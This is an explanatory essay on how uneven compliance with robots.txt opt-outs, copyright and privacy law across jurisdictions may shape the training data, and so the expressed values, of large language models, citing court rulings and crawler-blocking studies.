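# Uneven enforcement of data rights and whose values end up in AI models

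## The argument and the ideas it depends on

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a text continues. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models from very large collections of writing, much of it from public websites. The people who wrote and published that material often have a claim over its use. Copyright law gives them some control over copying, and privacy law gives individuals some control over information about themselves. Since 2023, many websites have also posted notices asking AI companies not to train on their pages. The term "data rights" covers all these claims, including those no court would enforce.

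Developers respect data rights to different degrees. One company faces a regulator who can fine it, another has publicly promised to honour website notices, and a third takes whatever it can reach. One argument is that this unevenness helps determine whose perspectives end up in capable AI models. It could change what text the more careful companies have left to train on. It could also give the less careful companies an advantage, so that more people use models built to those companies' preferences.

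### How web text becomes a model

The process starts with a crawler, a program that fetches a web page, stores it and follows its links to further pages. OpenAI runs a crawler called GPTBot, and Anthropic runs one called ClaudeBot. Many developers also draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that has stored hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024, *Consent in Crisis*). *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that filtered versions of Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama. Both models are now old, and leading developers disclose too little about their current corpora for outsiders to repeat the count for a new one.

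Raw crawl data is full of menus, duplicates and spam, so developers filter it. C4, RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb are public corpora that researchers filtered from Common Crawl. Some filters also judge the quality of the text. To make FineWeb-Edu, the company Hugging Face had a language model score half a million snippets for educational quality, trained a smaller model to score hundreds of millions more, and kept those that got at least 3 out of 5. A filter like that favours some writers over others, so the text is not a neutral sample of the web even before anyone opts out.

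Pretraining comes next and uses up most of the text. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is at bottom a very long list of adjustable numbers. At each point in the text it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then nudges the numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. Over the whole corpus, training pushes down the average

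L = −(1/N) Σ log q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens and q is the probability that the model gave to the token xₜ after seeing the ones before it. If one sorts the corpus by source, the same average becomes

L = Σ p(g) L(g)

where p(g) is the share of tokens that come from source g, and L(g) is the average over that source's text alone. So a source's share of the corpus is also its weight in pretraining. This is the basic reason to think that the mix of text could matter.

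A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. If asked a question, it may well respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer, and in some cases have it revise its answers against a written list of principles. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, but all of it bears directly on how the model should answer. At this stage, the company deliberately decides which requests the model should refuse and how it should handle contested political questions.

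### Opt-outs and the robots.txt file

An opt-out is a statement by a website or rightholder that AI developers may not train on its content. Some legal systems give such statements force and others do not. The usual place to make one is robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. The software engineer Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, long before anyone wanted it for this purpose, so that site owners could ask crawlers to stay out of parts of their sites. A complete file can be three lines long:

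```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The first two lines name OpenAI's and Common Crawl's crawlers. The third puts every page on the site off limits to both, since a single slash matches every path. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, sets out how a crawler should read the file. The crawler looks for rules under its own name. If it finds none, it follows any rules under an asterisk, which stands for all other crawlers. If there is no asterisk either, no rules apply. Anthropic's ClaudeBot could therefore fetch every page of this site without breaking a rule. A site with no robots.txt file is open to every crawler. Under the protocol, a site owner who sets no rules because they have never heard of AI crawlers has let them in.

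The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. Koster and colleagues write that "these rules are not a form of access authorization" and advise anyone who needs real control to use a security measure such as a login. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe the protocol as relying on good faith.

Because robots.txt rules apply to crawlers by name, a site can set different rules for different companies' crawlers, or for different crawlers from the same company. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather training text and OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT's search results, so a newspaper can refuse to supply training text and still appear in the search results. A third crawler, ChatGPT-User, visits a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to those visits. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a chatbot company trains on its users' conversations without further screening,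 text from a site that blocked the training crawler could still enter the training data through a conversation that quoted it.

Blocking CCBot in robots.txt has a wider effect than blocking GPTBot. CCBot is the name Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives for the archive's crawler. A site that blocks it is left out of future crawls, and so out of every corpus that a company, university or hobbyist later filters from them. But content "already in training sets stays there", according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. A developer who collected a site's pages in 2021 may still have them, while a newcomer who honours the site's opt-out cannot get them.

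The system may soon become simpler. On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support one shared signal against AI training. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes that site owners write an ordinary robots.txt rule with a purpose, AI training, in place of a crawler's name. The rule would apply to every provider that chooses to honour it. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that Kelley's draft has no formal standing with the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets such standards, though adoption by the four companies might make it the standard in practice. The signal was not yet in operation when specification.website described it, and Microsoft had named 1 February 2027 as its starting date. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*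 calls the effort voluntary and encourages other providers to join. The signal could even out how companies are treated, but only among those that honour it.

### The six premises

The argument about whose values reach capable models needs six premises.

1. Data rights bind some developers and not others.
2. The text that compliance removes is not a random sample.
3. The mix of text affects model values.
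4. Compliance costs capability or money.
5. Developers who avoid the cost gain ground.
6. Developers differ in the values they train in.

"Bind" in premise 1 has to cover both legal duties and voluntary promises, and a developer can meet one without meeting the other. A company might lawfully ignore robots.txt in one country, and a company that honours every robots.txt file might still break copyright law by training on pirated books. So when someone calls a developer compliant, it helps to ask which kind of compliance they mean.

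Premise 2 is plausible even without measurements. To opt out, a website owner has to know about AI crawlers, care what they collect and have time to edit a file, and owners differ in all three. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compares reputable news sites with misinformation sites and considers whether popularity might explain any gap between them, since popular sites tend to have more resources for managing access. Whatever the explanation, the balance of text in a corpus shifts if well-staffed newsrooms withdraw and one-person blogs stay.

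Premises 1 to 3 together imply that compliant developers lose more of some kinds of writing than of others, and that this loss shifts their models' answers. Premise 1 limits the shift to compliant developers. If every developer complied, all models would be skewed in the same way.

Premises 1, 4, 5 and 6 together describe selection among developers. According to this argument, compliance is a burden, the developers who escape it end up with stronger or more popular models, and those models have different values because different people made them. The argument does not depend on which texts disappear. Longpre and colleagues raise a version of this worry when they note that sites restrict some developers' crawlers more than others', which tends to favour less well-known companies.

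Either kind of selection can happen without the other. If opt-outs removed half of every kind of writing, the balance of viewpoints would stay the same, so there would be no selection among texts, but compliant developers would have half as much to train on and might well fall behind. If opt-outs instead removed mostly one kind of writing, and developers had enough other text that their models performed just as well without it, the views expressed by compliant models would shift, but those models would lose no users. Selection among developers also fails if premise 6 is false, because when every company trains in the same values, which company wins doesn't affect those values.

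A little algebra separates the two effects. Let s(d) be developer d's share of all AI use, and let v(d) be its model's score on some test of values. The score that an average use of AI meets is Σ s(d) v(d). If uneven compliance changes the shares to s′ and the scores to v′, the total change is

Σ s(d) [v′(d) − v(d)] + Σ [s′(d) − s(d)] v′(d)

The first sum measures the effect of changes in the models while their shares of use stay fixed, which is where selection among texts would show up. The second measures the effect of use moving from one model to another, which is selection among developers. The two sums can have opposite signs, so the effects could partly cancel. A single score is a crude measure of everything people might mean by values.

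### How removal changes the mix

How far the balance shifts depends on how much of each source disappears. Write p(g) for source g's original share of the corpus and r(g) for the fraction of its text that compliance removes. The source's new share is

p′(g) = p(g)(1 − r(g)) / Σ p(h)(1 − r(h))

where the sum on the bottom runs over all sources h and measures how much of the corpus is left.

In an invented example, a corpus of 100 million tokens is 80% from source A and 20% from source B. Opt-outs remove 55% of A's text and 4% of B's, which cuts A from 80 million tokens to 36 million and B from 20 million to 19.2 million. The corpus shrinks to 55.2 million tokens, and B's share rises from 20% to about 35%, even though B lost some text too. A developer who ignores the opt-outs still has the original corpus, with B at 20%.

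The balance between the two sources depends only on the ratio of their surviving fractions. In the example, 96% of B and 45% of A survive, so the ratio of B to A rises by a factor of 0.96/0.45, a little over 2. If both sources had lost 55%, their shares would not have changed. A developer could restore the old balance by using each remaining page of A about twice in training. But that would not recover the lost reporting or argument, and it would help only if the remaining pages resembled the removed ones.

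The formula applies to one developer at a time. Because robots.txt rules name individual crawlers, r(g) can differ even between two companies that obey every rule. It also differs between a company that has an archive from before the opt-outs and one that started crawling afterward.

A change in each source's share of the training data does not necessarily change the model's answers by the same amount. A good model will continue an article that opens in B's style in that same style, whichever corpus it was trained on. The shares should matter most when a prompt gives no hint about which source to imitate, such as a question that asks for an opinion without any context.

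### What "model values" means and how to measure it

Model values are the stances, priorities and refusals that a model shows in its answers when somebody tests it. The term does not imply that the model believes or wants anything.

One common method uses multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. Researchers put a question to a model and either read off the probability it assigns to each option or ask many times and count the answers. They then compare the result with the answers of different groups of people, for example by country or party. A simple measure of distance is half the sum of the gaps between the model's and the group's percentages for each option. If a model splits 70 to 30 on a question where a group splits 50 to 50, the distance is 20 points. The method is inexpensive and allows direct comparison with people, but a model's choice can depend on the order of the options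 or the wording of the question, so careful testers vary both. A model's multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what it writes in an essay.

Another approach is to ask a model the same question in several languages. Text in Chinese and text in English come largely from different publishers under different governments, so if a model answers differently in the two languages, the cause may be differences between the two sets of text. The cause may also be a loose translation, or post-training that concentrated on one language.

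A refusal rate is the proportion of requests on a fixed list that a model declines or deflects. Testers usually record it by topic, because two models with the same overall rate can refuse requests on different topics. Refusals often come from post-training, and sometimes from a separate filter the company has added, so they are weak evidence of how web text in the training data affected the model.

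None of these methods can show on its own where a value came from. To find out, researchers can test a model before post-training or, better, train two models that differ only in their training text and give both the same test.

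## What the law requires of developers in different places

The argument's first premise is that data rights bind some developers and not others. A company that trains on a newspaper's archive without asking could be in any of three legal positions, and people who complain about uneven enforcement often fail to distinguish them.

A company that trains AI on other people's work without permission may be acting lawfully. Japanese copyright law has an exception that covers commercial AI training, so a developer that copies articles in Japan usually faces little legal risk there. Another company may be breaking the law without facing any penalty. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books in 2021 and 2022, and no author sued over them until 2024. Or a company may be ignoring a request that has no legal force. The publisher Ziff Davis claimed that OpenAI had disregarded its robots.txt files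 and so broken the US law against bypassing digital locks. A federal judge, Sidney Stein, dismissed that claim in December 2025 and likened the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

The three positions differ in how long any advantage is likely to last. A developer that trains lawfully can count on keeping the text. One that ignores a mere request risks bad publicity, and the website may start blocking its crawler by technical means. An infringer faces an expected cost of roughly q × F, where q is the chance that rightholders find out and win, and F is what the developer would have to pay if they did. If a collection of books is worth $100 million to a developer and F is $1 billion, infringement is profitable on average when q is below 10%. Secrecy about training data keeps q low. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, points out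 that even in the EU, where developers must publish a summary of their training content, rightholders have no independent way to inspect a corpus.

### The European Union

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, a text and data mining exception, lets anyone, including a company, copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access and the rightholder has not objected. For online works, the objection has to be machine-readable. Article 3 has a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that no opt-out can override the Article 3 exception. A university and a company can therefore have different rights to copy the same web page.

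Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4 covers training a language model. The directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis that generates information, such as patterns and correlations. Pretraining finds patterns in text, but a model can also memorise passages and repeat them, and storing a song lyric goes beyond generating information about it.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that a lyric memorised by a model is a copy, even if it is scattered across the model's parameters and nobody can say exactly where it is (LG München I, 2025). The court accepted that the copyright exception for text and data mining covers the copies a developer makes while assembling a corpus, but refused to extend it to training itself.

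GEMA won again on 31 July 2026, this time against the AI music company Suno. The court found that Suno had infringed copyright by training on six works and ordered it to pay damages for several of them, according to China Daily's *Creator rights must not be erased by GenAI* (2026). LG München I (2026) noted that GEMA had declared an opt-out from text and data mining in the legal notice on its website.

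By contrast, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, thinks that the exception generally permits training. He published his opinion on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, the court's first case on generative AI, in which a Hungarian publisher complains about the use of its news articles by Google's Gemini chatbot. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises it. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have only begun their deliberations.

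Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar would not extend the permission to collecting from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or to bypassing technical protections. Szpunar also accepts robots.txt as a valid way to opt out. If the judges agreed, robots.txt, which Stein compared to a lawn sign, would have legal force in Europe, and a developer that ignored it could be infringing copyright there.

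But the judgment may not settle the question of training. Szpunar's main advice is that the two questions about it are inadmissible. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the special right of press publishers covers only "online use", which in Szpunar's view does not include training. Szpunar discusses training only for completeness, and *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) warns that some of its views on hypothetical matters are provisional. If the judges follow all of this advice, they will rule on the chatbot's answers and leave the disagreement with Munich unresolved.

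A German photographer's lawsuit over a dataset for training image generators may settle what form an opt-out must take. LAION, a non-profit association, published a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images with descriptions. To check that the descriptions fitted, it downloaded the images in 2021, including a preview of one of the photographer's pictures from a stock agency. The agency's website prohibited access by bots in a sentence of ordinary prose. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translation of the federal court's announcement, the photographer lost on appeal in Hamburg because he had not shown that software could read such a sentence in 2021. The appeal court also accepted LAION as a research organisation. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the exception for scientific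 purposes is unrestricted, so even an opt-out that software could read would not have helped the photographer against LAION.

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, now has the case (I ZR 281/25). Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training* covered the hearing on 3 September 2026, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the decision. The decision may have only a modest effect on language models, because the Hamburg court treated checking a picture against its description as data mining in itself and saw no need to decide whether training a model also counts.

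The LAION case shows that whether an opt-out works can depend on the date of the crawl. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar thinks a reservation in a website's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Language models can now interpret such sentences easily, so wording that failed to protect a picture in 2021 might protect one in 2026. The case also shows that a research body may lawfully build a collection that commercial developers then use, which the Hamburg judges did not see as a contradiction. But LAION published links to the pictures, not the pictures themselves, so a company that trains on the dataset has to download them itself and needs its own legal basis for doing so.

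The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they train them. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a summary of the training content. Both duties began on 2 August 2025. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) explains that developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers.

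A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it promise to obey robots.txt and to crawl only content they can lawfully access, and Kyrychenko and colleagues read the promise as applying to websites anywhere in the world. In 2025 Meta refused to sign. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies, but neither has made the code's promise about robots.txt. Companies that did sign face few checks. Kyrychenko and colleagues observe that developers document their own data filtering, and that the EU's AI Office investigates only after someone reports an infringement.

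The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers information about people even when it is already public. A developer needs a legal basis for using it and normally has to tell the people concerned. In December 2024 the Italian data protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. The fine shows what a regulator will attempt, but OpenAI appealed, so it doesn't settle what the law requires. In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne, Germany, refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest in doing so and that users could object. If other courts rule the same way, privacy law will keep such posts out of training data only when the people who wrote them take the trouble to object.

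### The United States

US law has no specific exception for AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. If training on a web page is fair use, the owner cannot opt out by objecting, though a login or paywall can still keep a crawler away.

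Two federal judges in California applied the four fair use factors to language models in the same week of June 2025, and both developers won on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on books was fair use because the model turned them into something very different. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them, and Alsup found that this was fair use too. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, but wrote that in many circumstances training on protected works without permission would be illegal. He thought these authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence.

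The judges disagreed about the fourth factor, the effect on the market. A model trained on romance novels might produce thousands of new ones and so reduce the human authors' sales, even if it never repeated any of their sentences. Alsup did not count this as a harm that copyright law should prevent. He compared the objection to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to more competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a class of schoolchildren cannot flood a market as a single model can. He thought a future plaintiff with good sales data might win. Neither ruling binds other judges.

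Alsup ruled against Anthropic on a separate issue, holding that fair use did not excuse the more than seven million pirated copies the company had downloaded and kept in a central library. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work when the infringement is wilful, so damages at trial for the roughly 480,000 books eventually included could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The court gave final approval in July 2026.

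The settlement covered only part of the infringement. Many of the seven million files were duplicates, but the settlement also excluded any book that its owner had not registered with the US Copyright Office in time. American publishers usually register their books, but many foreign and self-published authors do not, so they received nothing for copies that came from the same pirate libraries. In the gamble described above, F was about $3,000 for a registered book and zero for an unregistered one. If other developers expect the same treatment, they have less reason to keep foreign books out of their training data than American ones.

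On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected ROSS Intelligence's fair use defense. ROSS had trained a legal search tool on short case summaries from Westlaw, the research service it hoped to compete with. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the ruling settles little for chatbot developers. But it suggests that they are at greatest risk when they copy a work to build a direct substitute for it.

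That question is close to central in the most prominent case still open. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of millions of its articles, and argues that ChatGPT can reproduce them closely enough that readers don't need to visit the newspaper's website. OpenAI replies that its models learn statistical patterns and do not redistribute the articles. The combined lawsuits by news publishers and authors were still pending in November 2026. Until they end, it will be uncertain whether the largest American developers have been training their models lawfully or infringing copyright without penalty.

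### Britain and Asia

British law is stricter on paper than either EU or US law. Its exception for computer analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works for training in Britain generally needs permission. Kochetkov describes how the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 left this exception unchanged and only required the government to assess options for reform. The restriction has little practical effect on developers that train their models elsewhere. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI over its image generator, but during the trial it dropped its claim about training for lack of evidence that any had taken place in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's remaining copyright claim, holding that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it did not store Getty's photographs. The Munich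 court ruled very differently on memorised lyrics one week later.

Japan has gone furthest in the other direction. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed companies to copy works for any kind of information analysis. Kyrychenko and colleagues mention reports that this includes material from illegal sites. But Article 30-4 does not cover copying that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. As an example, 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs describes a developer who evades a publisher's robots.txt block on AI crawlers when the publisher plans to sell the same content as a database for analysis. An opt-out may therefore have some legal force even in Japan.

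Singapore permits commercial "computational data analysis" under section 244 of its Copyright Act if the developer has lawful access to the work. Contracts cannot override this permission, even if a website's terms of use prohibit AI training. However, the permission does not cover a developer who gets around a paywall, because that developer does not have lawful access.

China is harder to place. Rules in force since August 2023 say that companies offering generative AI to the public must respect intellectual property when they train, and need consent to use personal information. Chinese courts have also held AI platforms liable for infringing images that their users made. If one went by the text of the rules, China would look more demanding than Japan. However, the published cases concern what models produce much more than what developers put into a corpus, and the rules don't cover models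 that a company keeps for internal use. (The rules on political content are separate.)

India has no exception for AI training either. Its law permits "fair dealing" for listed purposes such as private research, criticism and news reporting, and it is doubtful whether a commercial developer's use fits any of them. The news agency ANI raised the question in the Delhi High Court when it sued OpenAI in November 2024. A government committee has since proposed a compulsory licence.

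| Place | May a company copy protected works for training? | Does an opt-out have legal force? | Enforcement as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Generally yes, with lawful access, though a Munich court disagrees | Yes, if machine-readable | German rulings conflict; the Court of Justice has yet to rule; the Commission can fine developers under the AI Act |
| US | Depends on fair use | No | Two rulings for developers on training, one against ROSS; $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books |
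| UK | Generally only with permission | Not needed, since silence is not permission | Getty dropped its training claim; little risk for training abroad |
| Japan | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Only in special cases | Few court tests |
| Singapore | Yes, with lawful access | No | Few court tests |
| China | No specific exception; developers must respect intellectual property | No explicit rule | Cases mostly about output |
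| India | No specific exception | No explicit rule | ANI sued OpenAI in 2024 |

The US government wants other countries to move closer to its own approach. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina on 2 September 2026, it urged them to make rules on how AI companies may use copyrighted material, according to CNA's *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work* (2026). 권's report for the Korean news agency Newspim, *美, G20과 AI 규제 완화 합의…'공정 이용' 원칙도 촉구* (2026), adds that the US called for a fair use principle and that the G20 members agreed on principles for loosening the regulation of AI and other new technologies. In a speech covered by IANS's *US Commerce Secy Lutnick urges AI-IP balance at G20* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the aim as a balance between AI and intellectual property, and warned that countries that fail to protect innovators' rights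 could lose investment.

An appeal like this does not change any country's law. If the EU adopted fair use, the biggest practical change might be to opt-outs. European publishers can now make a use unlawful by objecting to it in the right format, but under fair use they would have to argue each case in court. Fair use is still less generous to developers than Japan's existing rule. One American developer recently lost a lawsuit in which it relied on fair use, and the doctrine did not protect another from having to pay $1.5 billion.

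### What crawlers do in practice

Court cases mostly concern books, songs and the archives of large publishers. For the rest of the web, much depends on whether crawlers obey robots.txt. Researchers can test this by setting up a website whose robots.txt bars certain crawlers, then checking the server's log for any that fetch pages anyway.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt. Most of those run by big companies did, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but Bytespider, run by TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, did not. Most of the crawlers that fetch pages on behalf of AI assistants also ignored the file.

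Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a larger set of bots in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*. They studied 130 bots that visited their university's websites over 40 days, and changed the robots.txt rules during that time to see how the bots reacted. Bots were less likely to follow stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. The two studies are compatible, since a few famous training crawlers can obey the rules while many lesser-known bots do not. Together, they suggest that big companies' training crawlers obey more often than the crawlers that fetch pages to answer users' questions.

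Server logs identify a crawler by the name it gives, so they can miss one that gives a false name. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the American search company Perplexity of fetching pages under the name of an ordinary web browser after sites had blocked its declared crawlers. Cloudflare had created new websites that barred all bots, asked Perplexity about them, and received details of their content. Perplexity denied wrongdoing. It said Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it and confused crawlers with assistants acting for a user. Logs also don't show whether a developer has bought the same pages from a contractor. The good results for GPTBot and ClaudeBot are therefore weaker evidence about all of their owners' training data than about the two crawlers themselves.

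### Why the line does not follow borders

American and Chinese developers have both used books from pirate libraries. Bytespider's record suggests that Chinese companies are less careful than Western ones, but the record on books does not. Meta, like Anthropic, took books from pirate libraries, and Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour because the authors' case was weak. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in its paper *DeepSeek-VL* (2024) that it had used more than a million e-books from Anna's Archive, another pirate library, to teach a model to read documents. The main difference so far is that American authors were able to sue Anthropic in a US court and collect money.

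Compliance also varies within a single company. Anthropic's crawler obeyed robots.txt in tests, although US law may not enforce such requests. Alsup found the company's purchase and scanning of printed books lawful. Its pirated library was unlawful but went unpunished until the settlement. So the fraction of text that a developer gives up, r(g) in the earlier formula, can be high for news sites that block its crawler and zero for novels in the same year.

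The first premise is still true, but it is more accurate for particular texts than for whole companies or countries. Only developers that honour robots.txt lose recent web pages, and these include some of the largest in the US. For books, the pressure comes from American courts and falls mainly on developers that copied registered works from pirate sites and have enough money to be worth suing. A small developer that did the same may never face a legal claim.

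## Which sources withdraw their text

The argument's second premise is that some kinds of website withdraw their text more than others. Researchers have tested this mostly by grouping websites and counting how many in each group post an opt-out.

### How the restrictions grew

Few websites barred AI crawlers before the summer of 2023, partly because AI companies had given them few names to block. Then OpenAI announced GPTBot, and Google introduced Google-Extended, a name that sites can use to keep their text out of Google's AI training. Longpre and colleagues measured the change using the Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of websites, including their robots.txt files. They checked the domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and counted a domain's text as restricted if its robots.txt file completely shut out at least one of seven organisations (five AI developers, Common Crawl and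 the Internet Archive). By that measure, the restricted share of the corpora's tokens rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024.

The largest sources restricted their text much faster. Among the roughly 4,000 domains that supply the most text, the restricted share rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the corpus. For news sites in that group, it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Forums and social media also restricted a lot of text, so Longpre and colleagues expected crawls that obey robots.txt to shift toward company websites and online shops.

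Each developer lost access to less text than these totals suggest, because they include all the text of a domain that barred only OpenAI. In April 2024 the largest domains in C4 barred OpenAI from 25.9% of their text, Anthropic from 13.3%, Google's AI crawler from 9.8% and Meta from 4.1%. Some of the difference was accidental, since about 4.5% of sites barred crawlers called anthropic-ai or claude-web, names that Anthropic does not recognise, but did not bar its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

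Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI has since shrunk. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected archived files from reputable news sites. In May 2024, 52.7% of these sites barred GPTBot and 6.5% barred ClaudeBot. A year later, the figures were 52.5% and 42.0%.

Many sites also state restrictions in their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that sites supplying 45% to 55% of the three corpora's tokens limit crawling or reuse in their terms. Most crawlers ignore these terms. If the EU's highest court follows Szpunar and gives legal force to terms that software can interpret, developers might have to drop far more text than robots.txt covers. The amount depends on what counts as an opt-out, since many of the terms forbid crawling or commercial reuse without mentioning AI. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, searched the terms of websites in five central European countries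 for clauses reserving text and data mining or AI training, and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of sites had one.

Some publishers that had blocked AI crawlers let them back in during 2024. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, report that about three quarters of top newspaper publishers blocked the crawlers at various times from mid-2023. Within six weeks of blocking, visits fell by about 7% relative to publishers that had not blocked, or had not yet done so. Browsing data from American households showed a similar but less certain drop, so the missing visits were probably not all bots. Zhao and Berman suspect that readers saw the newspapers' names less often in chatbots' answers.

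### Reliable and unreliable news sites

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took 4,079 sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets for accuracy and political slant. Of these, 3,369 were reputable and 710 regularly published false or misleading stories. They fetched each site's robots.txt and searched it for the names of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. More than a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid file. Including sites without a valid file, the rates are about 58% and 7%.

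Most of this gap opened within a few months. The rate for reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% by January 2024, and was close to 60% in May 2025. Over the same period, the rate for misinformation sites rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Newsrooms seem to monitor individual crawlers closely. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity's crawler ignored robots.txt, 26 reputable sites that had allowed it on some of their pages blocked it completely.

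An earlier, smaller check gave similar results. Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), in *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, looked at 500 popular news sites that their employer, NewsGuard, had rated. NewsGuard licenses data to AI companies. Of the 414 sites with high ratings, 67% barred at least one of seven AI crawlers, compared with 9% of those with low ratings. But only 23 sites had low ratings, so the 9% is two sites, one of which was MSNBC.

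Popularity accounts for some of the difference. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked 14 misinformation sites among the web's 10,000 most visited and found that four barred an AI crawler, a much higher share than for misinformation sites in general. Among less popular sites, the two groups clearly differ.

Corpora built on Common Crawl depend on its crawler, CCBot. In May 2025, 48.2% of reputable sites blocked CCBot, compared with 3.1% of misinformation sites. If the sites that blocked it were about as large as those that didn't, the share formula implies that the ratio of misinformation to reputable news in a new crawl rose by a factor of 0.969/0.518, or almost 1.9.

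That estimate relies on robots.txt alone, but a website can also refuse a crawler at the server, whatever its robots.txt allows. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested for this by requesting every homepage under the name ClaudeBot. Reputable sites and misinformation sites refused at nearly the same rate (24.8% and 25.6%). Under the name Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. Hardly any of the misinformation sites that refused both names had a matching rule in robots.txt. Perhaps a hosting or security company was blocking the crawlers for them. A developer whose crawler meets this kind of refusal collects less misinformation than the robots.txt figures suggest.

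### Partisan sites

The reputable group contained only accurate outlets near the political centre and a few devoted to science. An accurate but strongly partisan magazine belonged to neither group. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti covered a wider range by collecting the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by the same organisation and recording which barred GPTBot.

They also sorted about 15,000 websites by audience, using earlier research that had linked half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and recorded which sites Democrats and Republicans shared. A site that only Democrats shared scores −1, one that only Republicans shared scores +1, and sites between −0.5 and 0.5 count as balanced.

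| Sites grouped by | Group | Share that bars GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the outlet | High | 55.4% |
| | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | Low | 3.7% |
| Political position of the outlet | Neutral | 58.0% |
| | Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| | Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| Audience on Twitter | Balanced | 18.5% |
| | Strongly Democratic | 7.3% |
| | Strongly Republican | 7.0% |

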